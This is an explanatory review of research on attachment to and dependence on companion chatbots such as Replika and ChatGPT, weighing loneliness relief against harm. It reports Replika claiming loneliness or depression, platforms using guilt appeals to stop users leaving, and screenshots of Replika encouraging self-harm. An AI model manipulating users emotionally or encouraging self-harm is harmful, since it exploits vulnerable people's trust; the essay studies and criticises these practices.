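Heavy use and attachment do not always go together either. An interviewee called AAN had two Replikas, at levels 43 and 37, which take a lot of chatting to reach. He felt no attachment to them because he regarded them as "merely programs".

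### When attachment becomes dependence

Emotional dependence on a chatbot means relying on it so much that it causes distress or harm. A person can be attached to a chatbot without being dependent on it, just as most people are attached to their partners without coming to harm.

In another article, *Friend, mentor, lover*, Xie, Pentina and Hancock (2023) interviewed Replika users and then tested a model using a survey of current users. They found that loneliness, trust and personification (treating the chatbot as a person) lead people to engage more with the chatbot. This engagement builds the relationship and can lead to psychological dependence. Personification is close to anthropomorphism, so attachment and dependence begin with much the same perception.

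Attachment is the outcome in the model from the study of relationship development, but a moderator in *Friend, mentor, lover*, where engagement strengthens the relationship more in people who are already attached. If both models are right, attachment and engagement could reinforce each other. The survey answers are consistent with that idea but do not establish it.

Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues (2022), in *Too human and not human enough*, describe dependence in more detail. They searched the Replika forum on Reddit for words about mental health and loneliness, and analyzed 582 posts that 500 users wrote between 2017 and 2021. Negative experiences appeared in 218 posts and positive ones in 144, and some posts described both. Because the search terms included "suicidal" and "panic attack", these numbers do not measure how common harm is among Replika users in general.

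Laestadius and colleagues call people emotionally dependent when they are excessively attached and want to continue the relationship even though it distresses them. They write that, unlike dependence on other technology, this involves feeling that Replika has its own needs that the user must meet. One user felt guilty about not talking to Replika enough and imagined her waiting by the phone. Another felt "extreme guilt" for having "raised" a depressed Replika, but could not delete it because it was their best friend.

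Replika encouraged these feelings by telling users that it was lonely and had missed them, and in some cases that it was depressed. Many of the people Xie and Pentina interviewed comforted their chatbot when it apologized or seemed sad, although they knew it was a program.

De Freitas explains this by distinguishing attachment from caregiving, the urge to protect someone who seems to be in need. A user who wants comfort from the chatbot and also feels responsible for it has two reasons not to leave. De Freitas cites an audit of five companion platforms, all of which used emotional pressure when people tried to end a conversation, for example by having the chatbot say it existed only for the user. In an experiment with members of the general public, such messages kept people chatting longer.

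Dependence also makes the chatbot's failures more dangerous, because a user who relies on it can't close the app as easily as a casual user can. Some users posted screenshots in which Replika encouraged suicide or self-harm. One user who had come to rely on it wrote that they were about to hurt themselves and had no "real people" to talk to, while Replika's unhelpful replies made things worse.

Users who wrote about loneliness generally said they had been lonely before they downloaded Replika, so the posts do not show that it made them lonely. For this reason, Laestadius and colleagues argue that the harms should be weighed against the benefits for people who have few alternatives.

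### A four-week trial with ChatGPT

An experiment can in principle show whether a chatbot's design makes people dependent. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

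The revised version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* reports that the assigned conditions had no significant effect on emotional dependence, loneliness, time with other people or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. Those who trusted it more and found it more socially attractive tended to be more dependent, which fits what *Friend, mentor, lover* found about trust.

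The first version reported that voice users were less dependent than text users after adjusting for how long they chatted. But the type of chatbot affected chatting time, which rose from 4.4 minutes a day with text to 6.2 with the expressive voice. Adjusting for time therefore compares keener text users with less keen voice users, which undoes the random assignment, so the revised result is safer.

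In the study by Fang and colleagues, participants chose how much to use the chatbot beyond the daily minimum, so it is unclear whether heavy use made people dependent or dependent people used it more. The researchers adjusted for how dependent people already were, but first measured this after a week of use.

The study's questionnaire also asked about distress at being separated from the chatbot. Such distress is a sign of ordinary attachment as well as emotional dependence, so the scores probably reflect both.

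Dependence started low, at 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week, and 72 percent of participants had never used a companion chatbot. Like Guingrich and Graziano's trial with Replika, this one is more informative about people who start using a chatbot for a study than about people who seek out a companion.

### When Replika changed

Replika's removal of erotic role-play in February 2023 let researchers see how people who had chosen the app reacted to losing part of it. De Freitas summarizes a study he co-authored that compared Reddit posts from before and after this change, and from before and after OpenAI replaced GPT-4 with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Both changes angered users, but Replika users expressed more sadness, used more language that suggested poor mental health, and more often wrote that their companion's personality was gone. In both groups, people who described the chatbot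 as an attachment partner were more likely to show signs of poor mental health and to want the old version back.

The same researchers asked Replika users how they would feel if they lost their companion. The users expected to mourn it more than a favorite app, brand, game character, voice assistant or car, but less than a beloved pet. They did not expect to feel noticeably more disappointed than they would over those other losses, which suggests that they imagined something closer to grief than to annoyance about a product.

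Distress at separation is better evidence of attachment than three statements about feeling attached. It is weaker evidence of dependence, since people also grieve for friends they never depended on in a harmful way. The posts came from people upset enough to write about the change, and the survey asked about an imagined loss.

Earlier, smaller changes to Replika had also upset users. One of Xie and Pentina's interviewees spoke of "post-update blues", and another said that his relationship with the chatbot changed completely when Luka restricted romantic content in the free version. Laestadius and colleagues found many distressed posts, some mentioning self-harm, after the company moved features behind a paywall in late 2020. A company can therefore harm attached users by changing or withdrawing a chatbot, even if using it daily had helped them.

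### Looking for overreliance in conversations

More recent work looks for harmful reliance in people's messages to chatbots. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines overreliance as emotional reliance that becomes compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces a person's autonomy. It lists 14 possible signs of overreliance and, separately, 35 kinds of harm. Three to five people then read each of 114 conversations, excluding pure role-play, that 110 adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika.

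At least one sign appeared in 63 percent of the conversations, but in only about 10 percent of the users' messages. Five conversations contained more than half of the messages with signs. Harm appeared in 12 conversations, or 10.5 percent.

Many of the signs behind the 63 percent figure are mild. The most common, in 58 conversations, was treating the chatbot as a real companion, for example by asking about its life as a spy. Details of the user's private life appeared in 35 conversations, some of which were among the 58. Pentina and colleagues would regard both as ordinary social interaction. Nguyen and colleagues found what they call emotional dependence in 16 conversations, but even this consists of seeking comfort from the chatbot, or using it as a safe haven in the terms of attachment theory. Only five conversations contained a statement that the user did not need to talk to other people.

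Reliance and harm also overlap more than they appear to. The list of harms includes "dependency" and "attachment", although Nguyen and colleagues write that attachment is not harmful in itself. They report that emotional dependence often occurs together with harm, but that harm is most often dependency, so part of the link comes from counting much the same thing as both dependence and harm.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether language models could detect the signs automatically, and judged the results satisfactory for 12 of the 14. One in five test messages contained the sign being tested, while emotional dependence appeared in about 1.4 percent of users' messages in the actual conversations. If a detector caught 80 percent of the real cases in such a test and 80 percent of its alarms were correct, then with the same error rates in ordinary conversations, fewer than one alarm in five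 would be correct. That share might be somewhat higher in practice, because the researchers deliberately included difficult messages in the test, but a company could not safely act on a single alarm.

In their literature review, Nguyen and colleagues cite Pentina, Hancock and Xie for the observation that users come to see a chatbot as a friend, partner or confidant. De Freitas cites the 2022 paper on the 14 interviews for users' habit of keeping the chatbot close. Both use what Replika users said about their relationships rather than the statistical path from human-likeness to attachment.

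### The advice to developers

Pentina, Hancock and Xie advise developers to make chatbots more human-like and authentic, so that people interact with them more intensely, but also to limit attachment in vulnerable users. If their model is right, these goals conflict, because a more human-like chatbot would probably increase attachment in vulnerable users too. In their user survey, each additional point of human-likeness went with about half a point more attachment, and people who used the chatbot for company were the most attached. Many vulnerable users are probably in that group.

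Pentina, Hancock and Xie defend making such chatbots on the grounds that users reported relief from loneliness during the pandemic, and this argument deserves to be taken seriously. One interviewee lived in rural Austria, 15 kilometers from the nearest city, and saw even fewer people than before the pandemic. Another worked opposite shifts to his wife and had no one to talk to when he came home. For them, the alternative to Replika was often an evening alone. Several Reddit users in the study by Laestadius and colleagues wrote that Replika had helped them significantly when they were suicidal.

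Experiments support part of this. De Freitas reports that talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or journaling, and about as much as talking to a stranger. The relief was temporary and did not build up over a week of daily use. In another study, texting a randomly chosen human peer every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot, though the human pairs had met briefly in person beforehand.

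Developers could keep much of this benefit by choosing more carefully which human traits to imitate. De Freitas recommends keeping comforting traits, such as empathy and constant availability, and removing guilt appeals and simulated distress when a user wants to leave. Removing these, along with claims that the chatbot suffers when alone, would probably reduce the sense of obligation that Laestadius and colleagues describe. It would not necessarily reduce attachment, because the comforting traits would remain.

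Making a chatbot more authentic and less human-like would not avoid the problem either. Users might stop worrying about the chatbot's feelings, but in the user survey, people who found Replika more authentic were also more attached to it. The conflict is less serious if the aim is to prevent dependence rather than attachment. But the surveys did not measure dependence, so developers cannot use them to tell which attached users are at risk.

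Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a chatbot respond to recurring patterns. If someone keeps asking it to judge their relationships, it could ask what they think before giving an opinion. If someone treats it as their only support, it could encourage them to consider turning to other people. This would require a company to monitor very private conversations, and would sometimes interrupt a relationship that was helping the user. In one of the donated conversations, a chatbot encouraged a woman to see a therapist. She replied that she could not afford one and was beginning to hate herself.
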